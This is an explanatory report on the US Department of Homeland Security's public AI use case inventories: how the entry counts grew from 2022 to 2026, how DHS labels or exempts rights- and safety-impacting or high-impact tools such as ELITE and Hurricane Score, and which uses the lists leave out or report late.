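# The US Department of Homeland Security's Public Inventories of Its AI Uses

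## What DHS publishes and how the number of entries grew

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is responsible for the country's borders, immigration system, airport security and disaster relief. Congress created it after the attacks of September 11, 2001, mostly from existing agencies. Those agencies, which DHS calls components, still do most of its work. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) guards the borders and inspects travelers and cargo. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests, detains and deports people inside the country and also runs criminal investigations. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for work permits, permanent residence and citizenship. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens airline passengers. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) prepares for and responds to disasters, and the Cybersecurity and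 Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian government networks.

Since 2022 DHS has published an AI use case inventory, a list of the ways these components use AI. Each entry is one use case. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that tells agencies what an inventory must contain. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. OMB sets no minimum or maximum size for a use case, so a phone app can take up two entries because two components use it, and a platform for building many tools can take up one.

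Inventory entries vary in how much they cover. ICE has one entry, called ICE Enterprise AI Assistant, for STELLA, a planned secure environment in which its developers will build and test applications of large language models. ICE described its plans in response to a public records request. It may update that entry or add others once teams start building on the platform, according to *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* (Wilkinson, 2026).

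An entry may describe a plan, a pilot, a working tool or a tool that DHS has given up. The total number of listed use cases includes every entry, while the number of active use cases leaves out the retired ones. Much of the confusion about the inventory comes from mixing up these two totals.

### Legal basis and releases

Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, first required agencies to publish inventories of their non-classified, non-sensitive uses of AI. Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later with the Advancing American AI Act. OMB's memo M-24-10, issued under President Biden in March 2024, added required safeguards for uses that affect people's rights or safety, and agencies began to report on those safeguards in their inventories. Memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025 during Trump's second term, replaced M-24-10 and kept the yearly inventory.

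DHS published its first inventory in 2022 and a longer one in 2023. That November, it added uses of facial comparison and machine learning to the 2023 list, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's notice *Homeland Security adds facial comparison, machine learning uses to AI inventory* (2023). DHS published the next edition in December 2024, four months after OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) set out a much fuller form. It revised that edition in July 2025, according to GovWin IQ's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding*.

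The 2025 inventory was published later than first planned. OMB had originally told agencies to send it their lists by November 4, 2025, and publish them by December 2, but the November deadline fell during that autumn's government shutdown, according to FedScoop, a news site covering federal technology. OMB moved publication to January 28, 2026. DHS posted its list that day and revised it in July 2026, mainly to complete its information about safeguards.

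DHS does not seem to have published a 2026 inventory yet, and OMB does not seem to have issued instructions for one. In mid-September, Wilkinson was still using the July revision. If OMB follows last winter's schedule, the next inventory would come out in late January 2027.

### What an entry contains

In 2023, each entry on the DHS website consisted of a name, a paragraph or two of description, the AI techniques involved, the stage of development and a contact address. I-485 Family Matching at USCIS is a typical entry in the archived 2023 page of DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*. Form I-485 is the application for permanent residence, and each application is based on an earlier immigrant petition filed through an employer or a relative. USCIS needs to pair the two to predict how many visas it will use. The only field it can match on is an identification number that petitions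 do not always include, and names and birth dates are less reliable. The AI model is meant to make those links with more confidence. The page has no standard place for the tool's supplier, its error rate or its effect on an applicant.

The form grew from 17 data fields in 2023 to 54 in 2024, according to Eric Hysen, then the department's chief information officer and Chief AI Officer. In *AI at DHS*, the post that accompanied the December release, Hysen (2024) explained that the new fields covered each tool's purpose, expected benefits and outputs, possible effects on rights or safety, and compliance with OMB's safeguards.

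DHS also produced a shorter version for general readers. *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* gave a summary, topic, deployment status and impact label for each use case, with a flag for face recognition. It also gave each entry an ID number that stayed the same when the name changed, which is what makes it possible to follow a tool from one edition to the next. (OMB's 2025 instructions allow agencies to strip the ID column from the public file.)

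For 2025 OMB cut the form back. Its instructions contain 32 fields, some of which bundle two questions together. Twenty-three can apply to any use case. They ask among other things for:

- the stage of development, the topic and the type of AI
- the problem the tool should solve, and what it produces
- the vendor and the date the tool went into operation
- the data behind the model, including personal information and demographic variables

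The other nine concern testing, monitoring, appeals and similar safeguards, and DHS has to answer them only for deployed uses labeled "high-impact". The rules therefore allow most rows of the spreadsheet to be short.

CBP Translate, another entry, helps officers talk with people whose language they don't speak. Hysen said CBP uses it for informal exchanges, not formal interviews. At TSA, the AskTSA assistant sorted travelers' questions and summarized their concerns for the human agents who replied. It had been in service since December 2024, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), and DHS deleted the entry in the July 2026 revision.

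ICE's tip-processing tool is newer. Supplied by the data company Palantir, it uses commercially available large language models to review and categorize tips from the public, so that staff spend less time reading and sorting them. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that, according to the entry, the models were not trained on agency data.

FEMA had ten entries at the start of 2025. Del Valle, a reporter at The Verge, described one FEMA pilot of the kind the inventory covers, which used generative AI to speed up hazard mitigation planning. Such planning sets out in advance how a community will limit the damage from floods, fires and storms.

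A third-party site, *US Department of Homeland Security AI Use Case Inventory*, shows the July 2025 revision beside the 2025 inventory and lets readers filter both by component, stage and vendor. It is useful for finding an entry, but DHS's own spreadsheets are the source to cite.

### The totals

The first inventory had 21 entries, according to *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. DHS components had sent 79 use cases to headquarters, where a technology office removed those outside the criteria, for instance because they were purely research or a component had flagged them as sensitive. Even in the first inventory, the total therefore depended at least as much on this screening as on how much AI the department had.

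GAO counted 50 entries in November 2023, while Hysen later gave the 2023 total as 67. DHS was adding entries that autumn, so the most likely explanation for the difference is that it added more after GAO's count.

Hysen counted 158 active use cases in the December 2024 edition. The counts for each component in the simplified inventory, as of January 2025, add up to 197, which would mean that 39 of the listed uses were inactive.

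The January 2026 figures differ, probably because only some of them include retired entries. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 238 use cases "being deployed". FedScoop reported more than 200 that DHS was actively working on, and its breakdown by impact label (51, 108 and 46) adds up to 205. The other 33 are probably retired, since OMB requires an agency that drops a use case to list it once more, marked as retired, before removing it. If so, the inventory lists 238 use cases, of which 205 are active. "Deployed" would then be wrong for both totals, because the active group also includes pilots and tools still in development, such as STELLA. This explanation is inferred from the published totals, and counting the spreadsheet's rows by stage would confirm or refute it.

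| Edition | Listed | Active | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21 | no figure | GAO |
| 2023 | 67 (50 in November) | no figure | Hysen; GAO |
| December 2024 | 197 | 158 | DHS; Hysen |
| July 2025 revision | no figure | about 150 | derived from FedScoop |
| January 2026 | 238 | 205 | Nextgov; FedScoop |

### How fast the list grew

When DHS released its 2024 inventory, it compared 158 active use cases with a total of 67 the year before, an increase of 136%. FedScoop's *Department of Homeland Security reveals nearly 160 ways it’s using AI* repeated the comparison, describing it as "a major jump". But the 67 included inactive entries. For example, the 2023 page marked SenTop, a tool for analyzing survey answers, as no longer in use.

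Correcting the mismatch makes the increase larger. The number of listed uses rose 194%, from 67 to 197. DHS has given no active count for 2023, but it must have been below 67, so the active total also grew by more than 136%. The department's use of AI may not have grown as fast, because tools that had been running for years also add to the total when they are first listed. Hysen said that during the year staff reviewed every known use again, searched for uses missing from earlier lists, and decided that DHS could now disclose at least some information about sensitive uses it had previously withheld.

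Growth from 2024 to 2025 is easier to measure, but the percentage depends on which uses are counted and on the starting date. The number of listed uses rose about 21%, from 197 to 238, while the number of active uses rose about 30%, from 158 to 205. FedScoop reported that active uses grew nearly 37%, but it measured from the July 2025 revision. That percentage implies a starting count of about 150, so DHS's active count had fallen by roughly eight between December 2024 and July 2025 before it rose again.

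Of these figures, 30% best measures how much the department's declared AI activity grew between the two annual editions. The listed total rose more slowly, probably because the 2024 edition carried more old material. DHS had chosen to keep information on use cases from earlier inventories, even ones it never deployed, while OMB's 2025 rule lets agencies drop a retired entry after it has appeared once more. Comparing the headline figures of 158 and 238 gives a misleading increase of 51%, because the first counts active use cases and the second counts all listed ones.

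The growth rate for the whole government also depends on which 2024 total is used. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gave 3,611 use cases across 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757. However, FedScoop reported that later additions had already raised the 2024 total to 2,133, which makes the increase 69%. On either calculation, the DHS list grew much more slowly than the government-wide total. The Department of Health and Human Services drove the government-wide growth.

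### What else moves the total

Hysen's post lists three features of the earlier inventories that make their totals hard to use. One is that they split some closely related tools into separate entries. DHS merged these in 2024, which lowered the total without reducing the amount of AI. For example, it combined two CISA projects for spotting anomalies, one in system logs and one in network traffic, into a single entry on network anomaly detection. DHS seems to have done much the same with commercial generative AI. The 2023 page had separate entries for tools that generate text, images and code. In 2024, according to Hysen, an entry covered employees' use of commercial generative AI products generally.

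Some earlier entries were also ideas that DHS never carried out. Ten of the twelve CISA entries on the 2023 page were at the "Initiation" stage, which suggests that early-stage projects were common. The third-party site's *Glossary* describes the corresponding stage in the 2024 data as the concept or planning phase. Projects at that stage may well become working systems later, but most of CISA's twelve entries were not yet tools in use.

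DHS staff disagreed about whether one of the 21 entries in the first inventory was AI. The inventory listed Automated Scoring and Feedback, a CISA system that attaches confidence scores to reports of cyber threats, as a machine learning tool. CISA staff told GAO in July 2023 that they did not consider it AI. The headquarters office that compiled the inventory replied that the system fit the executive order's broad definition, and the entry was still there that November.

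OMB's 2025 instructions list twenty everyday uses of commercial AI, such as drafting documents, writing code, transcribing meetings and sorting email. Agencies may report these uses collectively or individually, unless a use is high-impact, in which case it can't be grouped. ICE gave a Palantir coding assistant its own entry, although code generation is on the list. Two components with identical software could therefore report different totals. OMB also tells agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" in borderline cases, which raises totals where staff follow this advice.

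### Where the new entries came from

CBP has the longest list of any component, but most of the recent growth came from ICE. CBP went from 75 listed use cases in January 2025 to 83 a year later (11%), while ICE went from 27 to 51 (89%). The department's listed total rose by 41 over the same period, and ICE accounted for 24 of those. These are again counts of listed use cases, whereas Wilkinson put the number that ICE was developing or using in September 2026 at more than 40.

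FedScoop counted 25 new ICE entries since the July 2025 revision. They include tools to process tips, examine mobile phone data in investigations, confirm identities through biometrics, and detect people who deliberately misidentify themselves.

Law enforcement is the largest category in the 2025 inventory, with 86 of the 238 entries, according to Nextgov. CBP has 49 of them, ICE has 29, and the other components have eight. In the 2024 edition, Nextgov found 70 entries under "law and justice", seven of them already retired. The two totals are not directly comparable because OMB changed the topic categories between editions, so an entry could move into or out of the group without any change in what the tool does. The growth at ICE is firmer evidence of a shift toward enforcement, because ICE, unlike the categories, was not redefined.

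Palantir first appeared in the inventory in January 2026, with three products at ICE: the tip-processing tool, the coding assistant, and ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), which uses generative AI to help deportation officers extract information from records such as rap sheets and warrants. That date doesn't reliably show when the company began working for DHS. FedScoop noted that observers had long considered Palantir a familiar vendor there, and the entries on the 2023 web page had no field for a vendor's name.

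## How DHS decides which uses affect rights or safety

The impact label has more practical consequences than any other field in an inventory entry. OMB's memo requires the minimum practices, such as testing and monitoring, only if DHS decides that the label fits, even for a tool that helps officers find people to arrest.

### From two labels to one

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the memo known as M-24-10, created two labels. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organization, with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their:

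- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- equal opportunities, for example in housing or employment
- access to critical government resources or services

AI was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. A use case could be labeled both safety-impacting and rights-impacting.

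M-25-21 merged the rights and safety categories. OMB now calls AI high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on much the same list of interests as before. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, concluded that M-25-21 and the earlier memo cover largely the same AI. Friedler contributed to the earlier memo while working at the White House. Their conclusion seems right for DHS, although the new definition omits the environment and no longer mentions decisions that merely have the potential to affect safety.

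Both memos also list purposes for which OMB presumes that the label applies to AI. As Friedler and Selbst note, the Trump administration dropped election infrastructure and many education uses from the list. It also dropped forecasting migration and detecting emotion or deception, which are closer to DHS's work. The list still includes law enforcement uses such as biometric identification, social media monitoring and location tracking, as well as risk assessments of people seeking to enter or stay in the country.

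OMB also changed what triggers the presumption. Under M-24-10, it applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, and the agency could then argue that the output was not a principal basis for any decision. Under M-25-21, it applies to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision in a listed category. Read literally, this is circular, because an agency would have to decide whether the output was a principal basis before it knew whether the presumption applied. DHS seems to go by subject matter instead, since it still marks some entries "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", a status that would hardly be possible under the literal reading.

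### Who makes the ruling

By Hysen's account of the 2024 review, the senior official responsible for AI in each component went through each of its use cases with lawyers and subject experts and initially decided whether it affected rights or safety. At headquarters, the offices of the chief information officer, the chief privacy officer and the officer for civil rights and civil liberties then reviewed that decision. Hysen made the final decision as Chief AI Officer. He was also chief information officer, so he led one of the three reviewing offices.

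Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could exempt a use in a category presumed to affect rights or safety, and the officer could not delegate that decision. The officer needed a documented risk assessment specific to the system and its setting, and had to send OMB the justification and evidence within 30 days. Hysen said he considered how staff used each system in practice and whether its output was a principal basis for a decision that could affect someone's rights or safety.

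The terms are looser under M-25-21. An "appropriate agency official" can now decide that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. OMB receives the determination if it asks. The Chief AI Officer may reverse an exemption at any time, but no longer has to rule on a use before it is exempted. Agencies must still publish a summary of each determination and the reasons for it. DHS does not seem to have published an account of its newer process comparable to Hysen's.

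### How many uses carry the label

In December 2024 Hysen reported 39 uses labeled as affecting rights or safety, 29 deployed and ten not yet deployed. He had exempted another 27 that fell into categories presumed to affect rights or safety. An FAQ that DHS published the same day gives 40 labeled uses and 24 exempted ones. The 40 is the count for December 1, but neither document explains the 24. FedScoop counted 51 high-impact uses for January 2026, along with 46 that were presumed high-impact but exempted, and 108 others.

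| Active uses | December 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled | 39 (25%) | 51 (25%) |
| Presumed but exempted | 27 (17%) | 46 (22%) |
| Other | 92 (58%) | 108 (53%) |
| Total | 158 | 205 |

Between 2024 and 2026, the share of AI uses that DHS labeled stayed at about 25%, while the share it exempted rose from 17% to 22%.

This does not prove that DHS became more lenient. ICE added many tools during the year, and law enforcement tools often fall into presumed categories. DHS also may not yet have assessed some of the newly exempted uses in 2024. The American Immigration Council, an advocacy and research group, counted 105 active uses at the three immigration components and headquarters in the April 2025 update of the 2024 inventory. DHS had labeled 27 of them (26%) rights-impacting and described another 28 as "too new to assess". Without those 28, the labeled share rises to 35%. FedScoop's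 three groups for January 2026 include no such category, so DHS had presumably sorted these uses by then.

The labeled share also varied by component in the Council's count. USCIS had the highest, with seven of its 18 uses (39%). CBP had 14 of 59 (24%), and ICE, which arrests and deports people, had only five of 23 (22%).

*DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025), a post by the think tank New America, gives a different figure for 2024, 20%, because it divides the 39 labeled uses by all 198 entries it counted, including retired ones. The post also reports that DHS "initially classified" 33% of its uses as affecting safety or rights and later downgraded some. That percentage matches 66 out of 198, which is the 39 labeled uses plus the 27 exempted ones. If New America calculated it that way, the 33% mostly reflects OMB's presumption, and DHS may never have judged that all 66 tools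 met the definitions.

For the next edition, Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* counted 55 high-impact uses among all 238 entries, or 23%, along with 49 exempted and 134 others. Those counts add up to 33 more than FedScoop's. The same number of entries appeared to be retired, which supports the earlier explanation for the two totals.

By either measure, DHS labels a larger share of its AI uses than most agencies. New America put the average share at other agencies at 13% for 2024, and FedScoop found that the Department of Health and Human Services had labeled two of nearly 450 entries in its latest inventory. But a department that detains people and searches their belongings should have a high share, so the comparison does not show whether DHS labels enough.

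### Four rulings

The easiest case is a photo checker at USCIS. People who apply online for a work permit upload a photo, and the AI warns them if it is too poor to print on the card. They can replace the photo or ignore the warning, and Hysen said the tool had no effect on how USCIS decided the application. OMB presumed the tool was rights-impacting because it related to access to immigration services through biometrics. Hysen exempted it, and the label would probably have given applicants little protection.

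CBP's Autonomous Surveillance Towers, a more contentious case, stand along the border and use sensors to detect people, animals and vehicles. The AI distinguishes humans from objects shaped like them, and agents review every image alert before deciding whether to act. The towers fell under a presumed category, location monitoring in law enforcement, but Hysen ruled that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision affecting rights. He said his ruling would change if the model predicted whether a person belonged to a smuggling group, or if its alerts sent agents out without human review. Because of public interest, he still told CBP to meet the minimum practices by February 2025.

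DHS still exempted the towers in mid-2026, saying that the AI "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, objected that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. She is right that reviewing alerts is only a partial check, because an agent can dismiss a false alarm but will not review an image that the system never flagged. Still, an agent who looks at the picture can see whether it shows a person, and any arrest must be based on what agents find on arrival.

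By contrast, Hysen labeled ICE's Hurricane Score rights-impacting because it was one of the factors that informed officers' decisions. The model estimated the risk that someone released from detention into a monitoring program would fail to comply with it, based on information such as the person's past violations, their time in the program and whether they had a travel document. A higher score meant more intensive case management and potentially more surveillance, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. Under ICE's policy, officers were to treat the score as one of many inputs. Hysen applied the label even though he said the score did not itself make or suggest decisions on detention, deportation or surveillance.

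That label triggered a review, in which DHS found that ICE was not sufficiently testing the model's output for bias. Hysen's team and ICE then compared scores with records of who had absconded, to check whether accuracy varied meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin. Hysen reported that the model showed no demographic bias and that ICE would keep testing. His post gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large a gap would have counted as meaningful.

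Similar accuracy across groups also does not rule out other faults. Just Security pointed out that the bias test did not address two other risks that the entry itself listed: high scores for people unlikely to abscond, and unrepresentative training data. The immigration attorney Mackler (2026) described a feedback loop in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*. The model used how closely ICE was already monitoring a person as an input, so closer monitoring made a high score more likely, and a high score could justify even closer monitoring. ICE seems to have retired the tool since. In August 2026, Mackler called it "previously used", but she gave no date or reason.

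Human review does not easily explain why DHS ruled differently on the towers and Hurricane Score, because in both cases a person reviewed the output and made the decision. A more plausible explanation is that the score was a prediction about a particular person, which an officer had no quick way to verify, while an agent can check a tower's alert by looking at the image. Hysen's example of a model that predicts smuggling fits this explanation, though DHS does not seem to have stated it as a rule.

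Palantir's ELITE, in use at ICE since June 2025, is the hardest of the four. According to the 2025 entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, its language models extract addresses, which are often unstructured and hard to read, from criminal records. DHS exempted ELITE because its outputs are "limited to normalized address data", officers validate them, and enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation. But in the same entry, DHS also calls the outputs "enriched leads" that include those addresses. Officers decide which leads are actionable and share them to coordinate operations.

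Whether the exemption is justified depends largely on whether one judges the language model or the whole application. Tech Policy Press described ELITE as a tool that helps ICE decide which neighborhoods to raid. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest people* warned that officers are more likely to stop bystanders when they target neighborhoods instead of specific addresses. If the AI only copies addresses from documents, those objections apply mainly to the rest of the application, and OMB's instruction to evaluate the AI's "specific output" favors DHS. But officers choose which home to go to largely by its address, and a wrong address could send them to the wrong home. The case for the exemption therefore depends on how well officers validate the addresses, and the entry does not explain how they do this.

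### The dispute over human review

FedScoop found that DHS usually justified exemptions in its 2025 inventory by saying that the tool supported a decision without being the principal basis for it. Critics think this reasoning lets DHS exempt almost any tool as long as a person makes the final decision. Their argument combines three claims, some stronger than others.

Froude argues that human review does not remove a tool's influence, because by the time an officer sees an output, the system has already selected what to include, what to ignore and how to present it, and the officer cannot unsee the result. This is true, but every source of information influences the person who reads it, so the argument would apply to all of them. M-24-10 also distinguished between influencing a decision and being its principal basis. Significant influence was enough to raise the presumption that a use affected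 rights or safety. If it had also been enough for the label, the Chief AI Officer could hardly have exempted anything.

Critics also argue that people defer to automated output. OMB accepted that this happens, and M-24-10 defines "automation bias" as a tendency to favor a system's suggestions too much and overlook contrary information. There is some evidence of deference at DHS. ICE told lawmakers that officers may disregard a birth certificate if the face-matching app Mobile Fortify indicates that a person is not a citizen, according to Biometric Update's *Data, quotas and biometric surveillance are reshaping US immigration enforcement*. But DHS labels Mobile Fortify high-impact, so the example shows why review can fail, not that DHS exempted the wrong tools. The label also undercuts Froude's statement that DHS has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact. For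 any exempted tool, the useful evidence would be how often officers overrule it, but OMB does not ask for that on its 2025 form.

Just Security makes the broadest claim, that risk can come from the setting where a tool is used as well as from the tool itself. Its example is a real-time translation tool that ICE was developing. DHS exempted the tool, seemingly in part because staff would not use it alone for materials vital to someone's rights or benefits. Just Security thought agents would probably use it to explain rights and deadlines to migrants, who could lose those rights through a mistranslation. This is a persuasive criticism of the exemption. Just Security also argues that the immigration context makes any AI use rights-impacting. That objection applies more to OMB's rule, which directs agencies to look at the AI's output, than to how DHS applies the rule. It would also mean restoring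 the label for the photo checker.

The best argument for a narrow test is that OMB's categories cover much of what DHS does, so a label based on subject matter alone would apply to harmless and dangerous tools alike. The minimum practices take staff time, and hours spent assessing a photo checker can't be spent on a tool like Hurricane Score. The text of M-25-21 also supports DHS. In a footnote, OMB says that AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category without meeting the definition of high-impact AI, if its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision.

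DHS's position is weaker where it treats human review as sufficient, because OMB states in the same memo that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". OMB also uses the phrase "a principal basis", which Just Security reads as an important factor but not necessarily the main one. That reading is much more consistent with Hysen's ruling on Hurricane Score than with the exemption for ELITE.

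*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memo by the director of the Office of Personnel Management, written in consultation with OMB, offers a more workable version of the test. It does not bind DHS on enforcement tools, and Kupor notes that its assessments are not official OMB determinations. He calls the inquiry "functional, not formal," meaning that an agency should identify what its justification for a decision actually rests on. The AI's output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the underlying record and reaches a conclusion from it, but it is one if officials simply ratify the output. An agency's assertion that someone reviews the output is not enough without documentation.

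This test would probably still exempt DHS's towers, because the image gives the agent an independent reason to act. It might even have exempted Hurricane Score, if officers had documented their own reasons from the case file. For ELITE, the answer would depend on whether officers open the warrant and find the address there, which gives them an independent basis for it, or go to the address because ELITE displayed it.

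The public inventory cannot show which of these is more common. DHS has to answer OMB's questions about operator training, monitoring and independent review only for deployed high-impact uses. Once DHS exempts a tool because officers check its output, the department no longer has to report the information that would help outsiders judge whether those checks work.

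## Which AI uses the lists leave out or show late

DHS can label a use case only if it knows about the tool and counts it as AI. A use may be missing from the public list, or have a misleading entry, for four reasons:

- The rules exclude it.
- DHS has decided that the tool is not AI.
- DHS withheld the use or overlooked it.
- DHS listed it late or with the wrong status.

DHS leaves some of its most sensitive AI uses off the lists, as the rules allow, so a tool's absence does not prove that DHS broke a rule.

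### Uses that the rules exclude

For the 2024 edition, DHS named four exclusions in its FAQ:

- uses within an element of the intelligence community, the group of agencies that includes the CIA and the National Security Agency
- uses within a national security system, which in federal law means a computer system for purposes such as intelligence, military command or weapons
- research and development, unless DHS deploys the result in a real-world context
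- commercial or free products that DHS has not modified and that staff use for routine tasks, such as word processing and map navigation

The exclusion for commercial products probably leaves out little of public interest. It covers only unmodified products used for routine work, and Hysen gave email spam filters as an example. Babel, a commercial tool CBP uses to search the social media of people it is investigating, is listed. The research exclusion also stops applying once a tool is used in the real world, although a small field trial could arguably count as either research or real-world use.

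The intelligence exclusion leaves out more, especially at the Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A), which belongs to the intelligence community but has an explicitly domestic focus. According to Just Security, I&A has developed AI tools, and may be using them, for purposes including analyzing Americans' social media posts. Just Security finds this worrying because I&A has a history of targeting political expression, misjudging what online posts mean and circulating unreliable intelligence reports. An October 2024 national security memorandum governs the office's AI and does not require public disclosure.

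The exclusion depends on which part of DHS uses a tool, not on what the tool does. CBP has to list a tool for searching social media, while I&A can run a similar one without listing it. It is also hard for outsiders to tell which offices are excluded. I&A oversees what DHS calls its Intelligence Enterprise, which, according to GAO, also includes the intelligence offices of nine components. Most of those offices are not legally part of the intelligence community, so they should list their AI unless it runs on a national security system.

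There is little public evidence of how much AI the exclusion covers. In June 2024, Defense One (2024) quoted an official who wanted analysts to practice writing prompts before DHS had models that could run entirely in its classified environment. That suggests generative AI was not yet widely used in classified work, but the comment is more than two years old and does not cover other kinds of AI. Hysen said DHS would explain in April 2025 how it would meet the memorandum's requirements. The administration changed before that date.

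### A detention tool that DHS does not count as AI

After ICE arrests someone for an immigration violation, it uses a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to assess whether the person is likely to flee or endanger the public. The program uses information from the person's record, including criminal history, ties to the community and special vulnerabilities. It also makes recommendations for certain detention decisions. An officer weighs the program's output with other information and decides, and a supervisor reviews the decision.

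The tool is not in the inventory. Hysen said it only applies existing ICE rules, which staff used to work through on paper forms, and does not use machine learning or any other technique that learns from data. He concluded that the assessment was not AI because M-24-10 excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules".

If his description of the program is right, so is his conclusion. OMB also needs some limit, because otherwise a simple eligibility formula in a spreadsheet might count as AI. But the limit separates tools by how they work, even when their effects on people are similar. Hurricane Score was trained on records of earlier cases, so it received an entry, a label and a bias test, although by Hysen's account it did not recommend detention decisions. The Risk Classification Assessment does recommend them, and none of OMB's AI safeguards apply to it. Rules that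 people write can also be unfair, for example if they give too much weight to an old conviction.

Hysen said that the department's privacy and information technology policies still covered the tool. He discussed it because of significant public interest. DHS does not seem to publish a list of other tools it has examined and decided are not AI. Without the post, a reader who noticed the assessment was missing could not have known whether DHS had overlooked it or decided it was not AI.

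### Uses that DHS withheld or overlooked

In February 2025 the DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, released an audit of how DHS governs its AI. Nextgov later reported that, according to the audit, DHS had initially omitted 66 use cases from mandatory reporting, including ICE's facial recognition system. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* gave another figure: DHS had documented 13 uses at least a year after it was required to report them. Neither article says whether the 13 were among the 66. (The 66 omitted uses have no apparent connection with the 66 that DHS labeled or exempted in December 2024.)

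Nextgov gives no reason for the omissions. Some may have been deliberate, since DHS left uses it considered sensitive off its early lists. But Nextgov also wrote that the audit flagged DHS as delinquent, which suggests the auditors thought it should have reported these uses. "Initially" implies that DHS reported at least some of them later. The ICE system may have been among the facial comparison tools that DHS added in November 2023. At the time, Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), called DHS's late and incomplete disclosure "concerning".

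The inspector general's audit found that DHS and its components had no formal process to identify, review and validate the data they reported, according to a passage quoted in Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. DHS tracked its AI, but its procedures missed some of the information the inventory needed. The audit found 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds*. The inspector general told components to adopt the department's process for identifying, assessing and tracking AI uses, and DHS officials agreed with the findings.

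Two months before the audit came out, Hysen gave a much more favorable account, saying that the public inventory now included every use case subject to M-24-10, even sensitive ones that DHS had previously withheld. In early 2024, the department's AI Governance Board had ordered staff to disclose as many uses as possible, even if some details had to stay secret.

Both accounts may be accurate, since the audit could describe omissions from earlier editions that DHS had corrected by December 2024. The listed total rose by 130 between the 2023 and 2024 editions, more than enough to include the 66 previously missing uses. But the press accounts do not say whether the auditors checked the December list, or whether all 66 ever appeared on it.

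Hysen's statement is therefore best read as DHS's own assessment. The word "every" in it excludes I&A and tools that DHS considers not to be AI, because M-24-10 does not cover them. DHS also could not list a tool that a component had failed to identify, and the inspector general found that the process for identifying tools was weak.

### A listed tool that may not be AI

GAO found the opposite error, a use that DHS perhaps should not have listed. For its February 2024 report, GAO set out to examine both cybersecurity uses in the first inventory. CISA staff did not consider one of them, the threat-scoring system Automated Scoring and Feedback, to be AI. GAO concluded that the cybersecurity part of the inventory was inaccurate and that the error raised questions about the reliability of the whole list.

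The headquarters technology office compared the components' descriptions of their systems with the legal definition of AI and spoke with the components' experts, but it did not independently check whether the systems fit the definition. It relied on the components and on an existing review of technology purchases, which did not cover whether a system was AI. When the office requested changes, some components did not reply or did not approve them. The CISA staff who thought their system did not belong on the list told GAO they did not understand how to get it removed.

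One error in two entries is too little evidence to estimate an error rate across the inventory, and it may not have been an error, since headquarters disagreed with the CISA staff. GAO's evidence about the process is stronger, because nobody at headquarters was responsible for settling such a disagreement by examining the system. DHS later confirmed that the problem went beyond one tool when Hysen acknowledged that earlier inventories had included technologies that "were not actually AI".

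DHS agreed to GAO's recommendation that it verify submissions, and in October 2024 it issued guidance for a fuller review. According to GAO, each component now has an inventory manager responsible for the accuracy of its entries. The manager consults senior AI officials and people who know how each tool works and how staff use it, then decides whether the tool belongs on the list. An inventory lead at headquarters reviews the submissions for completeness and accuracy.

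GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented. Its explanation describes the guidance but mentions no new test of the entries, so the closure shows that DHS created a review process but not that the process works. The inspector general criticized DHS for having no formalized process four months after the guidance came out, but the auditors may have done most of their work before then. The new review should be better at catching doubtful entries than missing ones, because headquarters can question what a component submits but may never hear about a tool the component leaves out.

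### The translation tool and other wrong dates

The January 2026 inventory listed ICE's Real-Time Language Translation Services, developed with Microsoft Azure, as not yet deployed. In the July revision, ICE changed the status to deployed, with a start date of June 2025, according to FedScoop. By that date, the tool had been running for about seven months when DHS published the first version and about 13 months when it corrected the entry. The delay in publishing the inventory does not explain the mistake, because the tool was in use well before OMB's original deadline.

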